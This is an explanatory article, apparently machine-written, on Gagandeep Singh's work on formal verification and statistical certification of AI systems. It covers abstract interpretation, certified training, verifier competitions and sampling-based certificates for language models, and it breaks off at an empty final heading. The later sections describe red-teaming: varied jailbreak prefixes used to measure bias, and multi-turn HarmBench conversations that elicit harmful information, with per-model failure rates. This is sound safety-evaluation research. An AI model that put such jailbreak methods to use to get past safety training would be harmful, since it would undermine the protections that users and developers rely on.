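# Gagandeep Singh on formal guarantees for trustworthy and safe AI

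## Why Singh holds that testing is not enough

Gagandeep Singh is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who works on formal methods for artificial intelligence. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system should do and then proving that it does. Engineers have long used them on aircraft controllers and medical devices (*Towards Responsible AI*, 2025). Singh wants to extend them to neural networks, including the largest language models.

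Singh earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2020 under Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev. At Illinois, Singh leads the FOCAL Lab (Formally Certified Automation and Learning), whose stated aim is "theoretically principled approaches", as opposed to "IT WORKS". Singh also leads a working group on science and technology with the education researcher Jeremy Riel at the university system's Institute of Government and Public Affairs (IGPA). According to IGPA's *Science And Technology*, the group is giving priority to AI in order to inform policy in Illinois.

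Singh holds that claims about an AI system's safety need mathematical guarantees, because a good score on a finite set of tests cannot support such claims.

### The argument against finite testing

Developers normally judge a network by holding back part of their data, running the trained network on it and counting the correct answers. In *Trust and Safety with Certified AI* (2023), an invited talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Singh objected that this practice "cannot ensure DNN safety on inputs in the wild". (A DNN, or deep neural network, is a network with many layers.)

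In the monograph *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain that even a single safety requirement may cover infinitely many inputs, while a tester can try only finitely many. Good behaviour on the tested inputs therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. They warn that the untested inputs may be very numerous and may include some that occur regularly once the network is in use.

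For example, a network that recognises cars in photographs might be tested only on level pictures and then used with a camera mounted slightly crooked. A careful tester could rotate each picture by every whole number of degrees from five to the left to five to the right, but those eleven tests per picture would still leave out every angle in between.

A finite number of tests can still support a statistical guarantee, though. If a network makes no mistakes on a thousand random inputs, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of inputs from the same source, however many inputs that source can produce. Singh's own group uses this kind of inference to certify language models. But the thousand inputs cannot support a claim about a different source, such as the crooked camera, or about the rare inputs that an attacker looks for.

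Attackers are prominent in Singh's teaching. The overview of his fall 2025 UIUC course, *Advanced Topics in Programming Systems*, states that current AI systems "remain shockingly unsafe" and can do serious harm "either inadvertently or under adversarial manipulation". Three lectures on attacks come before the first lecture on specifications. They cover small changes to an input that make a network err, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training.

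According to the same overview, nobody has a principled understanding of when, why or how these models fail. This second diagnosis matters more for the argument than the first. An engineer who tests a bridge with a few weights can use the physics of steel to infer how it will bear the weights in between. There is no comparable theory for neural networks. Adversarial examples, where two pictures look the same to a person but get different labels from the network, show that a network can be right on one input and wrong on a nearly identical one. The word "shockingly" may still be too strong, because the attacks establish that a determined adversary can find failures, but not how often an ordinary user will meet one.

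Singh's recent talks offer an explanation for why developers still rely on testing. In *Formal Methods for the Era of LLMs*, Singh says that formal methods "are often dismissed as too rigid, complex, or unscalable" for the most advanced models. *Formal Methods for Language Model Systems* extends the point to agents and to models that handle images as well as text, and Singh (2026) repeated it in a June keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*. According to the abstract for another of Singh's talks, which Lummis (2026) circulated in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, this perception has led many researchers and developers to fall back on less rigorous alternatives, including benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) and red teaming (the deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave). The abstracts offer no evidence that perception is the cause. Developers may also have looked at the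 formal tools and found that they did not fit, a possibility that Singh's own co-authored work addresses.

### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee must refer to a definite requirement, which Singh and colleagues call a specification and build from two formulas. The precondition, φ, describes the inputs the requirement covers, and the postcondition, ψ, describes the acceptable outputs for those inputs.

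Take a photograph that the network correctly labels as a car. The precondition covers every picture that results from rotating this photograph by an angle between −*d* and +*d* degrees, for some small *d*. The postcondition says that the network's answer is "car". If *f* stands for the network and *f*(φ) for the set of all answers it gives on inputs in φ, the network meets the specification when

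*f*(φ) ⊆ ψ,

that is, when every one of those answers lies in the acceptable set. A single angle at which the network answers "truck" is enough to break it.

A verifier is an algorithm that checks whether a network meets a specification. It cannot run the network on infinitely many pictures, so it typically computes with a simple mathematical shape that contains them all, a technique called abstraction. A verifier is sound if it proves only specifications that hold, and complete if it can prove all of them.

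Soundness and completeness are hard to achieve together. Singh and colleagues point out that the verification of neural networks is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. A complete procedure exists for some simpler problems, such as robustness in networks that pass signals forward through ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. But these problems are NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves all of them quickly. The leading verifiers therefore give up completeness and keep soundness. If one of them finds a proof, the specification holds, but if it fails to find one, either the network violates the specification or the verifier may have been too imprecise to prove that it holds.

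Verifiers also differ in the access they need to a model. A white-box verifier uses the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, while a black-box verifier uses only inputs and outputs, which are all an outsider can get when a company keeps its model private. The monograph deals with white-box methods.

On white-box proofs about large language models, Singh's co-authored work comes close to the view of sceptics who call formal methods unscalable. In *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), Singh and six co-authors write that white-box techniques "fail to scale, suffer from severe precision loss" on modern language models, and need parameters that the owners of the leading models withhold. An outside critic goes slightly further in the online post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, calling any attempt to apply formal methods to the learned component a "nonstarter"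 because proofs about language models of the size in real use would take too many resources. Singh and his co-authors argue instead that, because some failures are inevitable in so vast a space of prompts, a practical guarantee should bound how often a model behaves acceptably rather than rule out every failure. They disagree with the sceptics about whether anything worth calling formal remains when white-box proofs are out of reach.

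### Local and global properties

The rotation specification is local because its precondition covers only inputs near one sample picture. A global property is not tied to a sample. For example, a bank might require that for every possible applicant, a higher income never lowers the credit score if nothing else changes. Singh and colleagues regard global properties as the stronger guarantee, but concede that they are hard to formulate for images and text. A single pixel, for instance, has no clear meaning of its own. Nobody can define the set of all pictures of cars in terms of pixel values, which is why people train networks to recognize them.

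The common specifications for images are therefore local, which limits how much verification can improve on testing. In the 2023 abstract, Singh speaks of "strong generalization on an infinite set of unseen inputs". The set is infinite, but all of it lies close to photographs the developer already had. If a developer proves the rotation property for a thousand test photographs, the proof covers a thousand small clusters of images around them, and a car in fog, or from an angle that nobody photographed, may fall outside every cluster. The monograph calls verifying local properties "not ideal" but better than trying single points. That defence is fair, because verification covers inputs near each test case that testing would miss.

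### The deployment cycle

Partly for this reason, the monograph treats verification as one stage in a loop rather than a final check. Developers first collect representative data and train a network for accuracy, as usual. An expert in the application then writes specifications for the situations in which the network will operate, by hand or with an algorithm's help, and a verifier checks the network against them. If too few specifications hold, the developers repair the network, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further), and check again.

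Once the network is in use, a monitor watches for inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a car recogniser trained in a dry climate begins to receive pictures of snow. The monitor passes samples to the expert, who writes new specifications for snow, and the network goes back for repair or full retraining. The loop is designed on the assumption that the first set of specifications will miss things. It also depends on the monitor, because a change the monitor fails to detect produces no new specification, and even a prompt alarm comes after the first unfamiliar pictures have arrived.

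According to the monograph, a safety standard can require only that "at least a significant fraction of all specifications be satisfied" before a network is fit for use, because safety, accuracy and efficiency can conflict. Larger networks tend to be more accurate but less efficient. A classifier that answers "car" to every picture satisfies any requirement to keep its answer under rotation, but it is useless. There may be no network that does best on all three counts, so developers have to choose a balance, and some will put accuracy above trust. Second-hand notes by someone who attended a 2025 workshop talk attribute a similar point to Singh, that safety and performance conflict in most domains and that people must work out how much risk they can accommodate.

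This concession changes what the word "guarantee" covers. If a sound verifier proves 900 of 1,000 rotation specifications, the network gives the right answer at every permitted angle for each of those 900, which no finite set of tests could establish. The other 100 may include real failures, or the verifier may just have been unable to prove them. But the network as a whole is again judged by a pass rate over a finite list. Somebody has to decide what rate is good enough, and the monograph gives no figure. A pass rate also gives a specification about a car parked in a showroom the same weight as one about a car crossing the road ahead.

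Singh and colleagues make a fairly modest claim for the result, that it is "a more reliable metric for measuring a model's safety" than standard empirical methods. They reason that if repair makes a network satisfy more of its specifications without changing its accuracy or speed, the repaired network is better because it is less likely to misbehave in use. This is easier to defend than a claim that the network is safe, but it still depends on specifications that resemble the conditions the network will actually encounter.

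### What tests establish, and what specifications miss

A failed test shows that a network violates its specification, whereas an incomplete verifier's failure to find a proof does not. A single rotated photograph that the network misclassifies as a truck is enough to refute the specification. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) write that testing is necessary but cannot by itself guarantee correctness, which is probably the common view among researchers in formal methods. Singh's practice fits this view, since the group has also published attacks, including a 2023 method for bypassing the safety training of open-source language models. So Singh's objection is to treating a clean test record as proof of safety.

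Some researchers outside Singh's group also hold that testing is not enough. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, contends that behavioural evaluation and red teaming, "however well-executed", cannot verify the most consequential claims that regulators are starting to ask about, such as the absence of hidden objectives in a model. This supports Singh's criticism of testing, but it lends less support to his case for formal guarantees, because it is hard to see what precondition and postcondition would express "no hidden objectives". *Position* instead considers studying a network's internal mechanisms, and finds that this method is still too immature to verify such claims.

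Any proof that a network meets a specification is only as useful as the specification. The rotation proof, for example, covers only rotations, so it gives no assurance about a car half hidden behind a bus. *Towards Responsible AI* contrasts testing, which checks particular scenarios, with verification, which covers every case within a given model of the world, and warns that verification's guarantees are only as good as that model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise makes the "100% guarantee" of formal verification conditional on specified assumptions.

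The problem is worse for language models, because the properties people care about start out as ethical ideas. Chaudhary and colleagues make this point, and describe the specifications in earlier verification research as generally "toy" ones, such as swapping words for others on a list. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* discusses an extreme case, a proposal that anyone synthesising DNA should have to prove it safe for humans. Biologists do not know enough about the human body to write that specification. The speaker was criticising more ambitious schemes than a rotation check, and Singh's published examples keep to narrower properties, but the lack of a usable definition is also an obstacle to global properties for images.

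Singh and colleagues also conclude in their monograph that networks "can satisfy safety properties but their behavior can still be untrustworthy". They base this on results from ProFIt, a method that splits a robustness proof into parts tied to individual neurons, keeps the parts that matter most to the proof and shows which input features they reflect. For networks with standard training, the proofs relied on spurious features that made no sense to humans. When training included a verifier, the proofs did not rely on those features, but they also missed some meaningful ones.

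AI may help write specifications, though so far only in part. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds no current system that turns ambiguous requirements in ordinary language into correct and complete safety specifications across open-ended tasks. As AI systems do more of the proving, mistakes in the specification become a larger share of what can go wrong. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, including by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing also covers only a finite number of inputs, so some of the confidence in a proof will still come from ordinary tests.

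## Proofs by abstraction, and where they stop scaling

Even with a good specification, exact verification of a ReLU network can require a great deal of computation, because in the worst case each added unit doubles the work. Singh's verification research therefore relies mostly on sound approximations, which require less computation.

### Why exact answers are costly

A ReLU unit leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it is linear on each side of zero and easy to analyse there. When a specification allows the unit's input to be either positive or negative, an exact verifier has two cases to check. With *n* such units, there can be 2ⁿ cases.

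A network with two units is small enough to check by hand. Let its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each take any value from −1 to 1, and let it compute

*z*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂,  *z*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂,

*y* = ReLU(*z*₁) + ReLU(*z*₂).

Suppose the specification requires *y* ≤ 2.5. When *z*₁ and *z*₂ are both positive, *y* equals 2*x*₁. When only *z*₁ is positive, *y* equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, and when only *z*₂ is positive, *y* equals *x*₁ − *x*₂. All three expressions are at most 2. When neither *z*₁ nor *z*₂ is positive, *y* is zero. So the true maximum is 2 and the specification holds.

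Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, has 300 units, so the same procedure could involve 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

Robustness verification for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and a test set in the yearly competition for neural network verifiers helps to show why. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the set's ReLU networks, which are built from logical formulas. Each network can produce a certain output only if some choice of true and false values makes its formula true. An algorithm that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore also quickly determine whether each formula can be made true, which is a well-known hard problem.

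Typical cases are easier than the worst case, though. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu specifications, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. In the original study, some of these had taken days, and some runs never finished. Modern tools are faster largely because a single bound that takes little compute can settle many cases at once.

### Abstract interpretation and DeepPoly

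Those bounds come from abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs. The verifier starts with a simple shape that contains every input in the precondition. For each layer of the network, it then computes a new shape containing everything the layer could output. If the last shape lies inside the set of acceptable outputs, so do the real outputs.

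This works only if no step loses a possible value. Let *D* be a shape, γ(*D*) the set of points inside it, *F* the exact effect of a layer, and *T* the verifier's rule for that layer. The rule is sound when

*F*(γ(*D*)) ⊆ γ(*T*(*D*))

for every shape *D*. It may add points that never occur, but it may not drop any that do. Sound rules remain sound when a verifier applies them one after another, so a designer can prove each rule separately and then combine the rules to suit the network's architecture.

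The simplest shape is a box, which records a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. In the small network, *z*₁ and *z*₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and *y* lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct but loose, because reaching it would require *z*₁ and *z*₂ to both equal 2, and therefore *x*₁ = 2. The box can't rule this out because it doesn't record that *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the same inputs.

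Singh, Timon Gehr, Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev published a remedy, DeepPoly, in 2019. It keeps the interval for each neuron and adds two linear expressions in other neurons, one as a lower bound and one as an upper bound. In the monograph Singh and colleagues treat it as the same abstraction as CROWN, which Huan Zhang and others developed at about the same time. When the input *z* of a ReLU unit can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU graph:

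ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*).

Here *l* = −2 and *u* = 2, so ReLU(*z*) ≤ 0.5*z* + 1. The verifier applies this line to both units and then substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain:

*y* ≤ 0.5(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + 1 + 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two *x*₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals, so DeepPoly can prove the specification *y* ≤ 3.5 and intervals cannot. Neither method can prove *y* ≤ 2.5, although it holds. DeepPoly's remaining error comes from the straight line. At *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, for instance, each unit outputs 1 but the line allows 1.5.

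A verifier can remove this error by bringing back some of the cases, a method called branch and bound. If *z*₁ is negative or zero, the first unit outputs zero and intervals already give *y* ≤ 2, so that case is finished. If *z*₁ is positive, DeepPoly's bound is still 3, so the verifier has to split again on the sign of *z*₂. In both of the resulting cases, *y* is at most 2. The proof needs three cases instead of four, which is a small saving, but in a large network a single good bound can eliminate a huge number of combinations. Given enough time, splitting always determines whether the property holds for a ReLU network.

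### The price of tighter bounds

Greater precision takes more computing time even without splitting. According to Singh and colleagues, the time DeepPoly's backward substitution takes for one neuron grows with the number of layers and with the square of the widest layer's size. Doubling a network's width thus roughly quadruples the time per neuron and also adds more neurons to bound. General polyhedra, which can relate any number of neurons in one constraint, are more precise, but their best rule for ReLU takes exponential time.

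In their monograph, Singh and colleagues compare the runtimes of three analyses for proving monotonicity, the requirement that a network's output never fall when a chosen input rises. Each analysis tries to prove this by showing that the derivative of the output with respect to that input is positive everywhere in the precondition. On a network that predicts income, the analyses took an average of 0.079, 12 and 39 seconds per input over 100 test inputs. At those rates, 10,000 inputs would take about 13 minutes with the fastest and four and a half days with the slowest.

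The slower methods can still be worth using, because a fast analysis proves nothing about monotonicity if its computed range for the derivative runs from slightly below zero to well above it. According to the monograph, standard program analysis loses a lot of precision because it treats the calculation of derivatives like any other code, so the co-authors developed rules specifically for derivatives.

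### The networks that verifiers handled in 2026

According to the monograph, one research group's abstraction-based verifiers have handled networks with up to a million neurons, and another group's have handled networks with more than 100 layers. Applications include aircraft systems, data centre management and job scheduling.

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition. Zhang, who also co-wrote the monograph, advises the Illinois team behind it. The tool combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The table gives its results on six of the competition's test sets, as Ladner and colleagues report them. Network size is given in parameters, the learned weights, which usually far outnumber neurons.

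| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

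Size alone evidently doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 specifications for VGG16, by far the largest network in the table, though some of them allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet the tool left more than a third of their specifications undecided. Their designers had made them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, because transformers are so hard to verify. These results make the method less promising for language models, which are also transformers and commonly have billions of parameters.

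The transformer success rate would be higher on ordinary images, because the organisers of that test set had removed the images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 specifications, but these need independent checking before anyone relies on them. The organisers had also removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so the test set can hardly expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

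The sentence classifiers are trained on questions a chatbot might receive, either about medicine or about whether the user is talking to a machine. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that receives a 30-number version of that list. The precondition is a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. The box can also contain points that match no real sentence, so some of the 662 refutations may not correspond to anything a user could type.

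### Training networks to be provable

According to the monograph, a verifier may prove a specification for a large network but fail to prove it for a smaller one, because the training method also matters. Certified training therefore puts the verifier inside the training loop.

For each training example, the verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs over all the permitted changes to the input. A loss function measures how far those bounds are from satisfying the specification, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. The verifier's calculations must therefore be differentiable, so that the algorithm can compute which way to move each weight. Adversarial training, by contrast, adds individual inputs that make the network fail. This often makes a network harder to attack, but verifiers usually still can't prove it safe.

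Suppose training can change the two-unit network only by multiplying *z*₁ and *z*₂ by a common weight *w*, which starts at 1. The interval bound on *y* is then 4*w*, so a training algorithm that relies on intervals must reduce *w* to 0.625 to prove *y* ≤ 2.5. With DeepPoly, whose bound is 3*w*, it could stop at about 0.83. The original network already satisfied the specification, so the algorithm made it less responsive to its inputs only because the verifier was imprecise.

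Singh and colleagues call this effect overregularisation and identify it as a cause of lost accuracy. A more precise verifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because its calculations can make the training problem too complicated to optimise well. The verifier also has to run at every training step. Box analysis is loose but remains useful here, since boxes often give good bounds for a network trained against them.

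Results from the 2026 competition show how much certified training can reduce accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen used recent certified methods to train image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 steps on a scale of 255 in each colour value, classified 83.5% of the unmodified test images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images that it classified correctly and that a verifier could prove robust, was 66.0%. For changes of up to 8 steps, the two figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks trained for accuracy alone routinely exceed 95% on the same unmodified images.

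Even these networks can be hard to verify. A wider version of the first one had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) but a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, and α,β-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14% of the images. Some of those images may well be robust, so the certified figure is a lower limit. Kaulen also assembled a set of 60 specifications from these and similar networks, weighted towards difficult ones, and Ladner and colleagues report that the best tool settled 38 of them. Verification time has become an obstacle to progress in certified training, because even a robust network has no guarantee until someone completes the proof.

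### Proofs that rest on meaningless features

*Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) introduced ProFIt, the method used to find robustness proofs that rest on spurious input features. ProFIt splits a proof into parts by projecting the shape that the verifier computed at a hidden layer onto each neuron separately. It then discards the less important parts as long as the rest are still enough to prove the property.

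Adversarial training filtered out only some of the spurious features. Combining it with certified training worked best, filtering out spurious features and keeping the meaningful ones that certified training alone can lose.

The proofs are still valid. If a verifier proves that a network calls every slightly altered version of a photograph a car, the network does so, whatever features it uses. The features matter for inputs outside the precondition. A network that recognises cars by a quirk of the background could pass every local robustness check and then fail on a new road. ProFIt has a weakness as a test of trust, because it relies on human intuition about which features are meaningful. A feature that looks like noise to a person might still be a reliable sign of a car.

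### The limits that the monograph concedes

In their monograph's conclusion, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that building verifiers takes a lot of manual effort and that the tools are inflexible and inaccessible. They also say the methods scale poorly, the bounds for large models are often too loose to be useful, and guarantees for whole systems remain weak.

The competition results support several of these points. To see what a non-expert could achieve, Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool made from standard components. It settled 1,551 specifications in the main track, about half of α,β-CROWN's 3,164. There was some progress on whole systems. One test set combines a controller, the physics of the thing it controls and a safety condition into a single network, and three tools settled all 12 of its specifications. But those systems have only two to six state variables, far fewer than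 a car in traffic.

The monograph's remedy is a compiler that generates verifiers from short descriptions. Programmers write these in ConstraintFlow, a language that Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues, including Gagandeep Singh, designed for this purpose (*ConstraintFlow*, 2024). A programmer states what the verifier should record for a typical neuron and how each operation in the network changes that record. For DeepPoly, the record is two numbers and two linear expressions. A description takes tens of lines of code, compared with thousands in existing libraries.

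Running such a description one neuron at a time would be far too slow, so *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a compiler that translates it into operations on whole arrays of numbers, which is how neural networks run efficiently.

ConstraintFlow also automatically checks, within a few minutes, that the rules are sound for networks of any architecture up to a fixed size. This is valuable because a method can be sound on paper while its implementation has bugs. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one.

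AI can also reduce the manual effort. Vibecheck, which came a close second, is a verifier built over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It received no penalties for incorrect answers, but that record covers only a finite set of tests, whereas ConstraintFlow aims to prove that a verifier's rules are sound.

Neither approach makes a given abstraction tighter. A compiler could produce a fast DeepPoly verifier from a few dozen lines, but without splitting into cases, the verifier would still compute a bound of *y* ≤ 3 for a network whose true maximum is 2. Such errors can build up from layer to layer in a deep network, so easier programming alone will not bring useful white-box proofs to the largest language models.

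## Statistical certificates for language models

Since 2024, Singh's group has certified language models by sampling. The researchers define a random source of prompts, sample from it, check the model's responses and calculate a likely range for the true failure rate. The result is weaker than a proof, because a certificate at 95% confidence can be wrong up to one time in twenty, but the method doesn't require access to the model's parameters.

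### Why the group changed method

The image specifications in the group's earlier work mostly allow small numerical changes to an input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Words in a prompt can't be changed by small amounts like this, and swapping one word for another may reverse the meaning of a sentence. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) add in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, which Singh co-wrote, that analysing small changes around an input doesn't naturally fit the ways people attack chatbots with prompts.

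Loose white-box bounds and private parameters were also practical obstacles. Randomized smoothing, a black-box method from research on image classifiers, avoids both. It adds random noise to an input many times, takes a vote among the network's answers and gives a guarantee about the result. However, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), the first version of the group's bias study, rejects smoothing for language models because the guarantee would cover the voting system rather than the model people use, and the repeated runs would require far more computation for each answer.

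Singh's teaching also moved toward language models. In 2023, the schedule for his UIUC course *CS 521* covered boxes, DeepPoly, exact verification, randomized smoothing and certified training, with language models only in one reading on attacks. By fall 2025, the lectures on attacks included jailbreaks, and the lecture on specifications included language models. New lectures covered training with human feedback, reading and steering a model's internal representations, forcing its output to follow a grammar, and guardrails. The schedule kept the lectures on white-box proofs (boxes, DeepPoly and exact verification) but no longer listed randomized smoothing.

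### How to compute a certificate

The procedure has four steps:

1. Define a prompt distribution, a random source of prompts that a program can sample.
2. Draw *n* prompts independently and send each one to the model.
3. Use an oracle, an automatic check, to decide whether each response is acceptable.
4. Count the failures, *k*, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the true failure rate.

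Clopper and Pearson published this interval in 1934. Its two ends are the rates at which the observed count would be only just believable. Let *X* be the number of failures in *n* independent trials. At 95% confidence, the lower end *p*ₗ and the upper end *p*ᵤ satisfy

P(*X* ≥ *k*, if the rate is *p*ₗ) = 0.025,

P(*X* ≤ *k*, if the rate is *p*ᵤ) = 0.025.

If there are no failures, the lower end is zero and the second equation becomes (1 − *p*ᵤ)ⁿ = 0.025. With 50 samples, *p*ᵤ is about 7.1%, so a model that never failed in the test may still fail on one prompt in fourteen. With 1,000 samples, *p*ᵤ is about 0.37%. Someone who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side and get 0.30%. To certify a failure rate below 0.01%, a tester needs roughly 37,000 samples with no failures, or about 56,000 with one failure.

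These equations do not include the number of possible prompts, which matters because a model that reads 2,000 tokens (the units into which it divides text) can receive about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. The calculation assumes that the tester fixed the number of samples in advance, so a tester who stops whenever the interval looks good cannot claim 95% confidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also criticises the way the bounds jump as samples accumulate. After 50 samples without a failure, for instance, a failure on the next one raises the upper bound from about 7% to about 10%.

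### Certifying bias

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2024), Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, including Singh, used this procedure to study whether models respond differently to different demographic groups. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

The team starts with a pair of prompts that differ in one attribute. For example, one asks the model to complete a sentence about a male engineer, and the other asks the same about a female engineer. The team excludes questions whose proper answer depends on the group, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent. For each sample, the team puts the same randomly drawn text in front of both prompts, sends them to the model separately, and uses the oracle to compare the two responses.

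The added text is a random string of tokens, a variation on publicly known jailbreaks, or a jailbreak with noise added to its numerical representation inside the model. Outsiders can add this noise only to open-weight models.

The team tested nine models on 250 gender pairs from BOLD, a dataset of unfinished sentences, and 48 race pairs from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that includes stereotyped statements. It drew 50 samples for each certificate, which took a minute or two on a reasonably fast model. The table gives the share of unbiased responses on the gender pairs for five of the models. The first two columns of results are ordinary test scores, and the other two are the certificates' average lower and upper bounds.

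| Model | No added text | One fixed jailbreak | Random text | Varied jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

The GPT-4 results are the best evidence for the method. A tester who tried only the fixed jailbreak would have concluded that it had no effect, but variations on it produced noticeably more bias. Variation can also weaken an attack. On the race pairs, Mistral's responses were unbiased 72.9% of the time with the fixed jailbreak, while its average bounds with the varied ones were 85% and 99%.

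The good results are less informative. Fifty unbiased samples give a lower bound of 93%, so the best result any model could get was 93–100%. Claude's results are at or near this maximum, which is compatible with no bias or with bias in one pair of responses out of twenty. Some of Claude's responses also counted as unbiased only because the model refused to answer. Each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so about a dozen in a set of 250 could have a range that excludes the true rate.

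### Conversations, reading and tools

Wang and colleagues extended the method to conversations. They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Of these goals, 28 concern chemical or biological weapons and similar dangers, and 40 concern cybercrime. For each goal they assembled 100 related questions. Their prompt distributions sample the questions at random, along a path of related questions, or based on the model's refusals. A conversation counts as a failure if the oracle, OpenAI's GPT-4o, judges that any response reveals the harmful information.

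Sampling is appealing because a benchmark of 20 conversations with five questions each tests 20 sequences, while recombining its 100 questions gives up to ten billion.

The team tested six models with 50 conversations per specification. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest failure rates on cybercrime, with median lower and upper bounds of 72% and 94% when the questions were random and some included a jailbreak. In the same test, Amazon's Nova Premier had median bounds of 0% and 7%, the same as for 50 conversations without a failure. Wang and colleagues attribute Nova's results largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content. Amazon funded the study and employed three of its six authors, so a replication by a team without ties to the company would be useful.

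Two other studies apply the same method to different skills. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh tested reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions generated from a medical database with more than 100,000 entries. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) covers agents that choose between software tools. In one test, the upper bound on their success rate stayed below 50% even though a suitable tool was always available.

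### Lumos

Each of these studies had its own sampling code, which made specifications hard to reuse or check. Chaudhary and colleagues designed the programming language Lumos to solve this problem. A short Lumos program defines the prompt distribution, queries the model and calculates the interval.

The programmer represents the possible scenarios as a graph, a set of nodes with links between them. For a conversation, each node holds a question, and links join questions with related meanings. The program picks a question at random, moves to a linked question that it hasn't used yet and continues for as many turns as the programmer wants. This random walk produces one conversation. The program puts its questions to the model and passes the responses to an oracle. A command called estimateProb repeats the process *n* times and computes the certificate. Lumos can also call other verifiers, including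 BEAVER, which bounds a model's output probabilities instead of judging one sampled response.

Every repetition starts from the same state so that one sample can't affect the next. Lumos can't enforce this on outside tools, so an oracle must keep no memory between samples and behave the same way throughout. The model must also stay the same. If a company updates its chatbot during sampling, the certificate describes a mixture of two models. After a later update, it describes the old model, which may no longer be in use.

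Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to certify two small open-weight vision-language models, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, which answer questions about images. They tested the models on simulated driving scenes and report using 200 samples for each specification. In one set of scenes, the question was whether a right turn was possible. In clear weather, the bounds on Qwen's probability of answering correctly were 78% and 88%. In heavy rain, they fell to 3% and 10%.

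The paper's abstract calls these responses "incorrect and unsafe", but "unsafe" needs qualifying. The road was always clear for the turn, so the right answer was always "yes" and Qwen's errors were all overly cautious. In the paper's example, Qwen advised against turning because visibility was poor. Unnecessary hesitation can cause accidents, but it is a different danger from driving into something. Llava's results on braking are more worrying. In clear weather, it correctly answered whether the car needed to stop only 19% to 30% of the time, and in one case it reported a clear road when a barrier was directly ahead.

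The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct Lumos programs for all the specifications in the paper, although the researchers had to revise some of their descriptions up to three times. A person still has to decide which scenes or questions the distribution should contain.

### What the interval leaves out

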